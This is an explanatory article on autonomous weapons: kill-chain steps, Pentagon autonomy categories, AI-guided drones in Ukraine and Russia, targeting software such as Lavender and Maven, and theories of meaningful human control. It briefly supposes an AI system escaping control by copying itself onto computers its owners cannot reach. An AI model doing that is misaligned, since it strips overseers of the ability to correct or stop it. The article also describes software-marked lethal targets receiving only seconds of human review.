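# Meaningful human control over lethal and nuclear decisions, and whether physical actuation changes AI risk

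## What is an autonomous weapon, and where can a person stand in the decision to fire?

Armed forces use software to find targets, to recommend strikes and, in some weapons, to attack targets that no person has specifically chosen. Weapons of this last kind are called autonomous weapon systems. Once someone activates one, it can select and attack a target without further human intervention. Governments, soldiers, campaigners and AI companies have argued about such weapons for more than a decade, and two questions recur. The first is who decides to kill when a machine does part of the work, whether the weapon is a single drone or a nuclear missile. The second is whether a system's ability to act on the physical world itself, rather than only produce text and code, changes the dangers of AI in general.

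The decision to fire usually consists of several decisions that different people make at different times.

### One strike, step by step

Militaries use the term "kill chain" for the sequence of steps from finding a target to checking the damage. The usual American version has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) gives the timing of a real case. At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, a report placed Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. At 2:48 a B-1 bomber changed course to strike it, and by 3 p.m. its bombs had left a large crater. Hussein survived. Either the report was wrong or he had left within the hour, and a faster or more accurate bomb would have helped only if the report was right.

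A more ordinary strike today uses a small drone that a pilot steers through its camera. In Ukraine, hitting one target with one such drone takes three to six people, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Besides the pilot, an operator watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer prepares the explosive, and a commander decides whether to strike. Suppose they are after a supply truck.

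First, a soldier or image-recognition software has to spot the truck in footage from a reconnaissance drone. CSIS describes the use of software for this as routine in Ukraine by now. Fixing the truck means establishing its exact position, and tracking it means keeping that position current while it moves. Computers do both well. Sandboxx's *What is a kill chain and why it matters for modern militaries* explains that the step soldiers call "target" covers choosing a weapon and a launch platform. Around this point, a person also has to judge whether the truck is worth attacking and whether the presence of people nearby rules it out. Software can propose an answer. A program that finds, ranks or recommends targets for a person to approve is a decision-support system.

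To engage a target is to attack it: the commander approves the attack and the pilot flies the drone at the target. Jamming may cut the radio link on the way, so some drones can keep tracking the target the pilot has marked and steer themselves through the last stretch. Another drone then flies over to assess the result, and software can compare pictures from before and after the attack.

Software can track a target or guide a weapon's final dive while the strike remains clearly a human decision. The disputes are about whether a person chose the specific target, such as a particular truck, and whether a person could still have stopped the attack.

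Those two acts may be days apart. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, planners work on scheduled strikes 72 to 96 hours ahead. The joint force commander approves the missions, and authority to engage then normally passes to the weapon's operator, who carries out a judgment that others made days earlier. An unplanned target goes through the same steps much faster, possibly within minutes. Software can help most in these cases, but a person also has the least time to check it.

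### The Pentagon's categories and the loop

Countries have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. The most quoted one is in the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a directive that binds the American armed forces. It classifies weapons by a person's role in selecting the target and gives little weight to how sophisticated the software is.

A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The weapon may find and rank potential targets, time the shot and guide itself to the target, as long as the operator chooses the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised weapon allows its operators to step in and end an attack "before unacceptable levels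 of damage occur". The directive classes it as autonomous because it still selects its own targets, although people often place it between the other two categories.

Public debate more often uses the image of a loop. The US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the two sets of terms as follows.

| Pentagon category | Loop term | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
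| Semi-autonomous | In the loop | Selects the target or the specific group | A homing missile fired at a chosen aircraft |
| Operator-supervised | On the loop | Watches and can stop the weapon | Phalanx ship-defence gun |
| Autonomous, unsupervised | Out of the loop | Activates the weapon | Harpy anti-radar drone |

The match is rough, because "in the loop" covers both a pilot who steers a drone by hand all the way to the truck and someone who taps "approve" on a machine's suggestion. The US directive requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Congressional Research Service (2026) points out in a separate note that this does not require a human in the loop. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and why to switch an autonomous weapon on.

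The first version of the directive, which the Federation of American Scientists reported in 2012, used "human operator" where the 2023 text has only "operator". The meaning is the same, since the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days from early June to issue an update, so the 2023 definitions may already have been replaced.

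Weapons that leave a person on or out of the loop are decades old. The Israeli Harpy, which had this capability in the early 1990s, is a loitering munition, a drone that waits over an area and destroys itself in striking a target. Its crew chooses the area and launches the drone, which circles until its receiver picks up an enemy radar and then dives on the source. Nobody chose that particular radar, which may not have been transmitting at launch. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* calls the Harpy "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The qualifier is partly justified, because a crew that launches a Harpy at one known radar site, with no other radar in range, has in effect chosen the target.

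Phalanx is a radar-guided rapid-fire gun that the US Navy has carried since 1980 as a ship's last defence against missiles. In automatic mode, a single gun mount runs the whole kill chain: it searches, identifies threats, tracks them, fires and checks whether the threat has gone. A missile near the speed of sound covers its last five kilometres in about fifteen seconds, which is too little time for a sailor to approve each burst. The crew decides when to turn the automatic mode on and can turn it off. Such guns fit a class that the directive exempts from the extra approval by senior officials that other autonomous weapons need. The class covers supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against fast or massed attacks and that fire at objects, not people.

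Neither weapon needs anything an engineer would now call AI. The Harpy detects radio signals from radars, and Phalanx calculates the speed and course of incoming missiles. Machine learning has widened the range of things a weapon can recognise to include those without a distinctive signal or flight path, such as a parked truck or a man with a rifle.

### When the chosen target scatters

A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a group as well as a single target, which makes it hard to distinguish from an autonomous weapon. The directive's examples of a "specific target group" are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels. A general class or type of target doesn't qualify, so an operator who orders an attack on any tank of a given model has not selected a target in the directive's sense.

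Just Security uses a hypothetical case to examine whether a person would still be in the loop if a target dispersed before the weapons arrived. Aerial reconnaissance detects a formation of enemy tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones to strike it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. The drones could then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

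Whether the strike is still semi-autonomous depends on what "formation" means. If it means those ten vehicles, the group exists wherever its members drive, and a drone that hits one of them is carrying out the commander's choice. If it means tanks moving together along that road, the group ceased to exist when they scattered, and the drones are now selecting the targets. The directive does not settle which reading is right. Even the first is technically demanding, because the drones would have to tell the ten tanks from an eleventh of the same model that was parked in the wood all along. Software trained to recognise a model of tank recognises a type of target, which the directive rules out. Unless something tracked each tank throughout, the strike has probably changed from semi-autonomous to autonomous in mid-flight, even though the drones, the software and the order stayed the same.

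Homing missiles have a smaller version of the same gap, which the directive allows. A "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous if its crew follows procedures that maximize the chance that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. A crew can reasonably expect this when the missile searches a small patch of sea for a few seconds, but a drone that searches several square kilometres for half an hour will come across other things. The difference is one of degree, and the directive sets no numerical limit beyond which a weapon stops being semi-autonomous.

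It does require a weapon to complete its attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else to break off or get further input from the operator. With the link jammed, the weapon can only break off. But the rule depends on the commander's intentions, and an order to destroy a formation does not specify what the commander wanted once there was no formation. Just Security adds that if the drones then violated the laws of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original strike would be responsible.

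### The law every strike must meet

The strike can be lawful even if the weapon is hard to categorize. Enemy tanks remain lawful targets after they scatter, and a commander might fairly say that hunting them down was the purpose of the mission. Lawfulness depends on international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict and applies to all weapons.

Its rule of distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objects, never at civilians or civilian property. They may fire on a tank behind a hedge, for example, but not on a tractor in the same place. Soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight may not be attacked either.

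Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage the attacker anticipates. Civilian harm and military advantage are different kinds of things, and there is no formula for weighing one against the other. The answer can also change within minutes, for example if a tank drives out of an empty field and stops beside a school.

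The duty to take precautions falls on the people who plan and decide on an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that spare civilians as far as possible, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that it would break the other rules. In the scattered-formation case, this duty is the hardest to meet because the tanks have moved from a road that someone checked to a village that perhaps no one has checked.

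The older weapons meet these rules largely because of how and where they are used. A Harpy's receiver detects a radar signal but not the houses around the antenna, so its crew has to judge the surroundings before launch. Phalanx fires at objects in the air around a warship, where civilians are usually absent.

### What a weapon can do and what its user permits

A weapon's category can depend on whether it is classified by what it can do or by how it is used. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition from the American company AeroVironment, could pursue a selected target after losing the data link, but operators flew them by hand until the final dive. The Altius drones of Anduril, another American arms company, can recognise and track targets, coordinate with one another and, by Just Security's account, run an entire mission alone. They could therefore serve as autonomous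 weapons, but Anduril has marketed them with an operator "on the loop", and its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final call on each target, which would make them semi-autonomous in use.

The directive's definitions overlap. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets, and semi-autonomous if its makers or users *intend* it to attack only targets a person has chosen. Under a literal reading, an Altius might be both. Just Security resolves the conflict by counting a weapon as autonomous only if it is "able and authorized" to select targets, which fits the way soldiers use weapons but adds a condition that the definition lacks. Capability alone would also be a poor test, since it would include drones whose users never let them choose targets. Still, a rival state or a worried supplier has reason to look at capability first, because an order or a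 software setting can lift the restriction overnight, and an outsider inspecting the drone would see no difference.

### Effectors, software and loss of control

CSIS argues that a focus on drones overlooks the software where targeting decisions are increasingly made. Software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and decides where each drone goes can "select and engage" targets in the directive's sense, or soon will. CSIS therefore proposes to count any agent that can do this as an autonomous weapon system, whether it sits in a munition or runs as the software that commands one. The current directive covers only weapon systems and expressly excludes unarmed platforms and cyber capabilities, so it can leave out a program that picks targets for a human commander while covering the drone that flies to them. The proposal would close that gap, but CSIS says it would bring in any military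 agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That might include much ordinary intelligence software, and rules written for testing munitions would need to be rewritten to fit the broader definition.

CSIS uses "effector" for the drone or munition that delivers force. The proposal also leads from weapons to AI in general, which requires the broader engineering sense of the word. In that sense, an effector is any device through which a system acts on the physical world, such as a motor, a valve, a robot arm or a weapon. Physical actuation is an AI system's direct control of effectors. A disembodied AI is a system whose only direct outputs are information: text, code or commands to other software.

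These definitions depend on the word "direct". A targeting program that shows coordinates to a commander is disembodied, but the same program has physical actuation if it is connected to the launch controls, even though it chooses targets in the same way. Some cases fall awkwardly between the two. A command to a drone's autopilot, for example, is formally a message to other software. It seems sensible to call this physical actuation when no person or safeguard between the message and the motor can block the command.

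Loss of control, unlike autonomy, means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. If a Phalanx gun fires at a friendly aircraft, that is an unintended engagement under the directive, possibly a disastrous one, but the crew has not lost control of the gun if they can still shut it down. An AI system with no effector could escape control, for instance by copying itself to computers that its owners cannot reach.

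## How much do weapons and targeting systems already decide?

Software already steers many drones into targets people have chosen, and it proposes targets for people to approve. Reports of weapons that chose their own targets are rarer. They are also harder to check, because most come from one side in a war or from a company that sells drones.

### Why jamming favours autonomy

A pilot who flies a drone through its camera needs a two-way radio link to receive the picture and send commands. Jammers overwhelm that link with radio noise. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from March 2025, Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, and use larger ones to cover wider areas. Hills and buildings can also block the signal. Even a working link may deliver the picture two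 or three seconds late, and in that time a truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves about 30 to 40 metres.

These problems matter most in the final approach, so Ukrainian engineers concentrated on automating it. Manufacturers told CSIS that with the VGI-9, a widely used guidance system, the pilot flies towards the target area and, if the signal is jammed, switches to a cruise mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it is past the jamming. The pilot then looks for a target on the video feed, confirms it by eye and turns on the lock. The drone then dives by itself, though the pilot can still adjust its course if the link holds. In combat, the recognition software locks on from about a kilometre away, well outside a 300-metre jamming zone. A person therefore finds the target and decides to attack it, and the software tracks it and flies the attack.

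CSIS puts the success rate of strikes at around 10 to 20 percent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 percent with it. It calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, which is right only if the starting rate is near 20 percent. From 10 percent, the gain would be at least sevenfold. The figures come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, not from a trial that flew the same drones at the same targets with and without the software. They are consistent with another figure from the interviews, that units now often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Some of the gain has little to do with jamming, because the software also partly makes up for a shortage of good pilots. Highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent by hand, and a beginner can learn the automated mode in a day or less.

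In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex describes a strike 20 kilometres away on what looked like a Russian tank. Without the AI guidance, he said, "we simply could not hit it". He also said that the system has a memory of what cars and motorcycles look like, and that if he marks a car from two or three kilometres away, the software adjusts to it. This adjustment only carries out his choice when there is one car on an empty road, but if two cars were parked side by side, it could determine which one the drone hits.

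The technology has spread quickly. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with such software, out of nearly two million that its industry built that year. In September 2026 the Ukrainian defence ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* reported that successful AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold since January, but did not give the starting number. The ministry had just tested guidance modules from seven companies. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, pick up a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Passing required two hits in three attempts, and six companies passed. The ministry gives no indication that it jammed the drones or put civilian vehicles on the range, so the results show that a module can follow a vehicle, but little about whether it can tell the right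 vehicle from the wrong one.

The ministry maintains that a human still makes the decision to strike. Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom* reports that military officials said the same in October 2026, while developers warned that autonomous weapons were getting closer. Russia has built drones on the same principle. Its Tyuvik attack drone strikes by itself after an operator has selected the target, according to the developers' description in the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

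Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, followed this pattern over a much longer distance. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups by hand on their screens. Each quadcopter could correct its flight path after losing the radio signal, and its onboard vision could identify and prioritise targets. This leaves some doubt about whether the operator or the drone picked each aircraft. But a row of bombers parked on a military airfield is a very clear target group, and the US directive would count a drone that picks one aircraft from such a group as semi-autonomous.

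Ukraine gives software more freedom when the target is another drone. Defence Industry Europe's *Ukraine scales autonomous interceptor drones able to engage Shahed-type UAVs* describes an interceptor that flies to an incoming attack drone, then identifies, tracks and engages it by itself. Ukraine is expanding its use after combat tests in the Kharkiv region. The interceptor is closer to Phalanx than to the truck hunters because its targets are machines in the air that arrive fast and often in large numbers, and a mistake is less likely to kill anyone.

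### Weapons reported to have chosen their own targets

The case people cite most often is from Libya. In March 2020 the government in Tripoli, with Turkish help, launched an offensive against the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. A year later the United Nations (2021) panel monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported that uncrewed combat aircraft or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish loitering munition. The panel wrote that these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

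The panel's text does not support the headlines that called this the first killing by an autonomous weapon. The "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or a remotely piloted aircraft hit any given convoy. The panel names no date, place or victim of an autonomous attack, and the "significant casualties" it mentions a paragraph later are air-defence vehicles. It was writing about smuggled arms and mentioned the drones to show how smuggling had changed the war. It lists the sources for that whole part of the report together (confidential military sources, UN mission reports, think-tank papers, its own analysis and social media commentary), so a reader cannot tell which of them the Kargu-2 claim rests on. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) calls the episode a "possible use", and IntelliNews' *Turkey ‘possibly behind world’s first battlefield killing by autonomous combat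 drone’* points out that the panel did not establish whether the drone was in autonomous or manual mode.

The drone's manufacturer, STM, denies the UN panel's account. Its chief executive, Ozgur Guleryuz, told reporters that the drone depends on "a manual operator pressing a button", according to the EurAsian Times. Nobody has published flight data that would settle the dispute. The Turkish defence official Ismail Demir, quoted in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, said that Turkey's armed forces have an unambiguous procedure for the final order. That procedure may not have bound Libyan units, and Demir's answer does not address what the drone can do. The panel's report is fair evidence that such a weapon reached Libya, but weak evidence that it ever picked a target there unaided.

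More is known about Russia's V2U, a propeller-driven loitering munition. Ukrainian military intelligence first noticed it at a public event in Kazan in September 2024, and its first known use in combat was in Ukraine's Sumy region in February 2025. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) summarizes what Ukrainians learned from recovered drones. The V2U carries a 2.9-kilogram warhead, a camera and a drive full of stored imagery, which it apparently compares with the ground below to navigate without satellite signals. American Tomahawk cruise missiles were already matching images in the 1980s, according to AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*. The V2U's computer is built around a Jetson Orin, a small AI module from the American chipmaker Nvidia. Ukrainian intelligence says the drone can "autonomously search for and select targets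 using artificial intelligence".

Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert who has inspected the wreckage, estimated that by May 2025 Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 of these drones a day. He also described an attack that month by seven of them on the village of Velykyi Burluk. In his account, the drones detected vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market, formed a circle, using colours painted on their wings to identify one another, and then dived. Long War Journal offers two explanations, assuming the targets were civilian and the drones found them without human help. The software may have been unable to tell civilian vehicles from military ones, or its makers may have programmed it to attack both, since soldiers on both sides drive civilian cars.

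A third possibility is that a pilot was flying the V2U by hand through its mobile-data router, which has a Ukrainian SIM card. An observer on the ground could not have known whether this was happening. CSIS is inconsistent about the V2U. In its 2026 paper on definitions, it says that no one has fielded "true end-to-end" autonomy on a drone, but it also calls the V2U fully autonomous and says Russia already fields such systems. The V2U can probably select targets, given its hardware and the number of recovered drones, but how often it does so in combat is unknown.

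On 6 July 2026, Russian drones hit a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. If the Ukrainian findings are right, no one was piloting the drones remotely. Meduza (2026), an independent Russian news outlet, summarised the New York Times investigation of the strike. The drones, of a cheap type called Molniya, had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the group of about six was transmitting. They carried Nvidia modules. The module from the drone that struck was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could view its stored terrain images and read code that, they said, showed which kinds of target the software could recognise. Reporters saw two similar wrecks with their modules, but the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that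 experts believe these are the first deaths Russia has caused without a human in the loop.

Investigators think an operator programs the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a gas station, and the drone then picks the object to hit, such as a propane tank. Whether the drone is "fully autonomous" is therefore debatable. If someone ordered a strike on that gas station, a person chose the target and the software chose only where on it to hit. A gas station is ordinarily a civilian object, so on this reading a person made the worst decision. If the operator supplied only a route, and the drone could attack any tank it recognised at the end of it, the software chose the target. In either case, nobody can call back a drone without an antenna once it is in the air.

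Ukraine has run its own trials. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the drone maker Aero Center, described a single test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar to New Scientist, and SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered Terminator Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* retells his account. Ten quadcopters flew several kilometres to a designated area, then switched to what he called "Terminator mode" and found and attacked targets independently. He said they killed Russian soldiers, which would put the test ahead of Zaporizhzhia. Small Wars Journal (2026) traces the claim to him alone. He has a product to promote, but he was also admitting to something Ukrainian officials say their forces do not do.

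Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, said in July 2026 that the armed forces were testing systems in Russian-held Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza reports that no deaths from those attacks have come to light. The ministry's assurance that a human makes the decision may be true of the guidance modules it buys in bulk, but not of the systems being tested in Crimea.

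### Software that draws up the target list

Militaries use decision-support systems before anyone launches a weapon. The best-known examples are the Gospel and Lavender, which the Israeli army used in Gaza. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender marks people. Most of what the public knows about them comes from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed intelligence officers for +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication.

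The Gospel mainly increased the number of targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that intelligence officers used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that during the 2021 war the system produced 100 a day, of which the army attacked half. The software found structures and proposed them as targets, but analysts still examined each recommendation, and commanders ordered the strikes.

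Six officers told Abraham (*'Lavender'*, April 2024) that the Lavender system scored individuals in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Early in the war that began in October 2023, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army approved the list for general use after officers checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90 percent of them correct. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man.

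If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Nobody outside the army can check that figure, and a mark did not always lead to a strike. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The officers said Lavender predictably mismarked police and civil defence workers whose communications resembled those of militants, people who shared a name with a militant, and people who had been given a militant's old phone.

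The Israeli army rejected this account, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack. It said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the army's directives. In both accounts, software combined the data and a person approved each target. They differ on whether the output served as a list of suspects and on how much checking followed. The officers spoke anonymously but gave specific numbers and procedures, whereas the army cited rules in its reply and gave no review times or error rates. Rules and practice can differ in wartime, so parts of both accounts may be true.

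The American counterpart is Maven, which began in 2017 as a project to detect objects in drone footage. The Maven Smart System now combines many kinds of intelligence on one screen for targeting staff. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that it had helped American forces find targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria that month, and that a person checked each step that involved AI. Bloomberg also reported that in army exercises, human analysts correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time and less than 30 percent in snow. Those results predate much of the recent progress in AI. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. This effectively made it the main system in the Pentagon's effort to connect the services' sensors and weapons. CSIS notes that Maven's developers built it for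 intelligence and targeting, and that it does not direct thousands of drones in real time, as some planners would like.

In the 2026 war with Iran, AI automated or advised on parts of the kill chain that come before and after someone aims and fires a weapon, according to Just Security, which does not tie it to particular strikes. Commercial language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, suit this work because much of it involves reading and comparing reports and drafting plans. By the time of the war, the American company Anthropic and the Pentagon were in a dispute over the use of Anthropic's model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons. Scale AI, another American company, promotes what it calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents not only sort information but also "plan, test, and execute" actions in several steps. Just Security says it is unclear where such agents would fall in the Pentagon's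 categories. An agent that offers a commander three ways to attack a convoy is a decision-support system, but it has also decided which options to leave out.

### A human trigger and a machine's choice

Who chooses a target is a separate question from how the weapon reaches it. A Ukrainian drone that has locked on to a truck flies its last kilometre with nobody steering, and its pilot may have no way to stop it, but the pilot looked at that truck and chose it. The officers who described Lavender also said that the army often used unguided bombs against junior militants. These bombs have no software, and a pilot releases them by hand on a commander's order. But if the officers are right, a machine supplied the name of the man in the house, and a person spent about 20 seconds on the decision to target him.

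The Pentagon's definitions classify the first weapon as semi-autonomous. They do not cover autonomy in the second strike, because they apply to weapons and the bomb is an ordinary one. A ban on autonomous weapons that followed those definitions would leave both strikes legal and would not restrict the software behind the second. Requiring a person to pull the trigger would not restrict that software either, because a person already does.

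How much of the choice is left to the software depends on what the person approving the target receives. An analyst who searches for targets and uses a program to double-check them has made the choice. An analyst who receives a ranked list can remove names but will rarely learn who was left out or why, and has less time for each name as the list grows faster. People also made earlier decisions when they picked the data that Lavender learned from and set the score above which a person counted as a militant. Abraham's sources said that this threshold changed during the war and that lowering it added people to the list. An officer who lowers it by a few points may affect more people than any pilot does, without reviewing any individual target.

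## What makes human control of a weapon meaningful?

A pilot who picks out a truck on a video feed and an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name from a list are both humans in the loop, but the officer may lack the kind of control the pilot has. This is usually called "meaningful human control," but people who use the phrase disagree about what it means.

### Article 36 and the button

The phrase "meaningful human control" dates from *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy by Article 36, a British group that campaigns for legal limits on weapons. A minister had promised parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But two years earlier, the Ministry of Defence had written that it would be "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports targets to a supervisor to one that fires based on its own sensor data. The ministry thought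 this could be legal if the system could apply the rules on distinction and proportionality, though it expected that to be difficult. Article 36 pointed out that someone always sets some of the parameters of a weapon's mission. So a promise of human control rules out almost nothing unless it specifies how much control humans will have and over what.

The group started from the premises that a machine should never apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses a button without understanding what will happen is not in control. In a briefing for members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) wrote that control has to be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

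The 2013 paper used these ideas to set requirements for each individual attack. The operator and planners need adequate information about the target area, why the system suggested a particular object, the mission's aims and the effects the weapon will have in that area. A person must start the attack by a positive action, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. One attack may cover several objects, but control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each require fresh thought about the target and its surroundings. Article 36 (2016) added requirements that the technology be predictable and transparent and that someone be able to intervene in time.

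Others soon adopted the phrase but dropped the words "individual attacks". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* (2014), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, asked whether they meant control over weapon systems, over the functions that select and attack targets, or over individual attacks. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum by Human Rights Watch and IHRC, a Harvard law clinic, used the phrase to mean control over selecting and engaging targets. The choice matters in practice. The crew of a Phalanx gun can switch it off, so they control the weapon system, but they don't control its individual shots.

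### Informed decisions and tested weapons

Horowitz and Scharre (2015) looked at weapons that armed forces already use to work out what makes human control meaningful. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, they imagine a person in a room who presses a button every time a light bulb goes on. If each press fires a weapon, a human has fired it, but that person knows nothing about the target or the consequences. They compare this with a fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft too far away to see. The pilot also depends entirely on sensors and computers, may have only seconds to decide, and leaves the steering to the missile. But the pilot combines what the sensors show with knowledge of the missile and the situation, and judges whether the shot is lawful and appropriate.

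"Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems: A Primer" (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) concludes that control is meaningful when three conditions are met. First, people make informed, conscious decisions about the use of the weapon. Second, they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they are acting lawfully. Third, designers have built and tested the weapon, and the armed forces have trained its operators, so that the operators can control its use effectively. The third condition is needed because, even when people make good decisions, a weapon that is lawful when it works may attack a large number of wrong targets when it malfunctions.

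No single person needs to know everything about an attack. A pilot who bombs a planned target may rely on the lawyers and commanders who approved it, and each of them is responsible for their own part. People also don't need to be able to recall the weapon after launch. Horowitz and Scharre set no limit on how long a weapon may search or over how large an area, and they leave open whether control belongs at the level of the single attack, the rules of engagement or the design. A month later, in a statement to states meeting at the UN, CNAS (2015) declined to say whether those states should adopt the concept.

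### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, base their account of such control on the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. The first condition can fail in someone with a severe phobia, who sees good reason to act and still cannot, and the second fails in someone who has been brainwashed. The paper treats an autonomous weapon as part of the process through which a commander acts, and adapts both conditions to that process.

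Their "tracking" condition requires the whole system, people and machines together, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They borrow the logic from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let P be the statement that children are present at the target. The system tracks P if two things hold:

- If P were true, the system would indicate that P.
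- If P were false, the system would not indicate that P.

The system must also act on the answer. If the commander would spare the target because of the children, it has to hold fire.

The conditions concern what *would* happen, so a good record is not enough to meet them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It made no errors, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Software that recognises tanks could have the same flaw, and its makers might learn of it only when the weapon mistook a tractor for a tank because of the field it was in. No sensor is perfect, so someone also has to decide how much reliability is enough for a given purpose.

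"Tracing" requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, or to be in a position to understand this. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them answerable for what it does, though nobody has to accept responsibility formally. This is demanding because one person must meet both requirements. Suppose the programmers know exactly where the software fails but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders know they will have to answer for it but overestimate the software. The weapon is then outside meaningful human control, even though everyone means well. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes the purpose of the term as preventing such responsibility gaps, in which no moral agent is responsible.

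Tracking does not require the reasons to be good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count a weapon as under control even when a commander knows it cannot tell soldiers from civilians and uses it to gain an advantage from an unlawful attack. The weapon does what the commander wants, and the commander is culpable. The Zaporizhzhia gas station strike may have been under human control in this sense, if an operator deliberately entered the station as the destination.

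### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its supervision

The most practical account is *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Its starting point is that something in the environment triggers an autonomous weapon, so the user does not know exactly what it will hit, where or when. The user must therefore have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in the place where it will operate, and must exercise judgment and intent in each specific attack.

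Boulanin and colleagues describe three ways to keep a weapon under meaningful human control. Users can limit the weapon itself by restricting its targets, area, operating time and explosive effects, and by making it shut down if it exceeds those limits. They can control the surroundings, for example by using the weapon only where there are no civilians or by putting up barriers and warnings. Or they can supervise the weapon and intervene. Most situations require all three, and when one is weak the others must be stricter. For instance, if an enemy may jam the radio link, the user cannot rely on supervision and needs a narrower range of targets and a reliable fail-safe.

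The human control a weapon needs depends heavily on the kind of target. A warship or an incoming missile is military by nature and will still be military in an hour. A bridge or a house may be a lawful target only while the enemy is using it. A soldier can surrender at any moment, so weapons that attack people are likely to need human supervision in all circumstances.

Supervision takes staff, too. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who studied robots in military operations: the number of people needed equals the number of vehicles plus the number of payloads plus one safety officer. One drone with one payload needs three people, and ten such drones need 21. Supervisors also have to actually think about the target. If they only rubber-stamp a machine's choices, Boulanin and colleagues warn, their weapons could be autonomous weapons "masquerading as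 remote-controlled systems".

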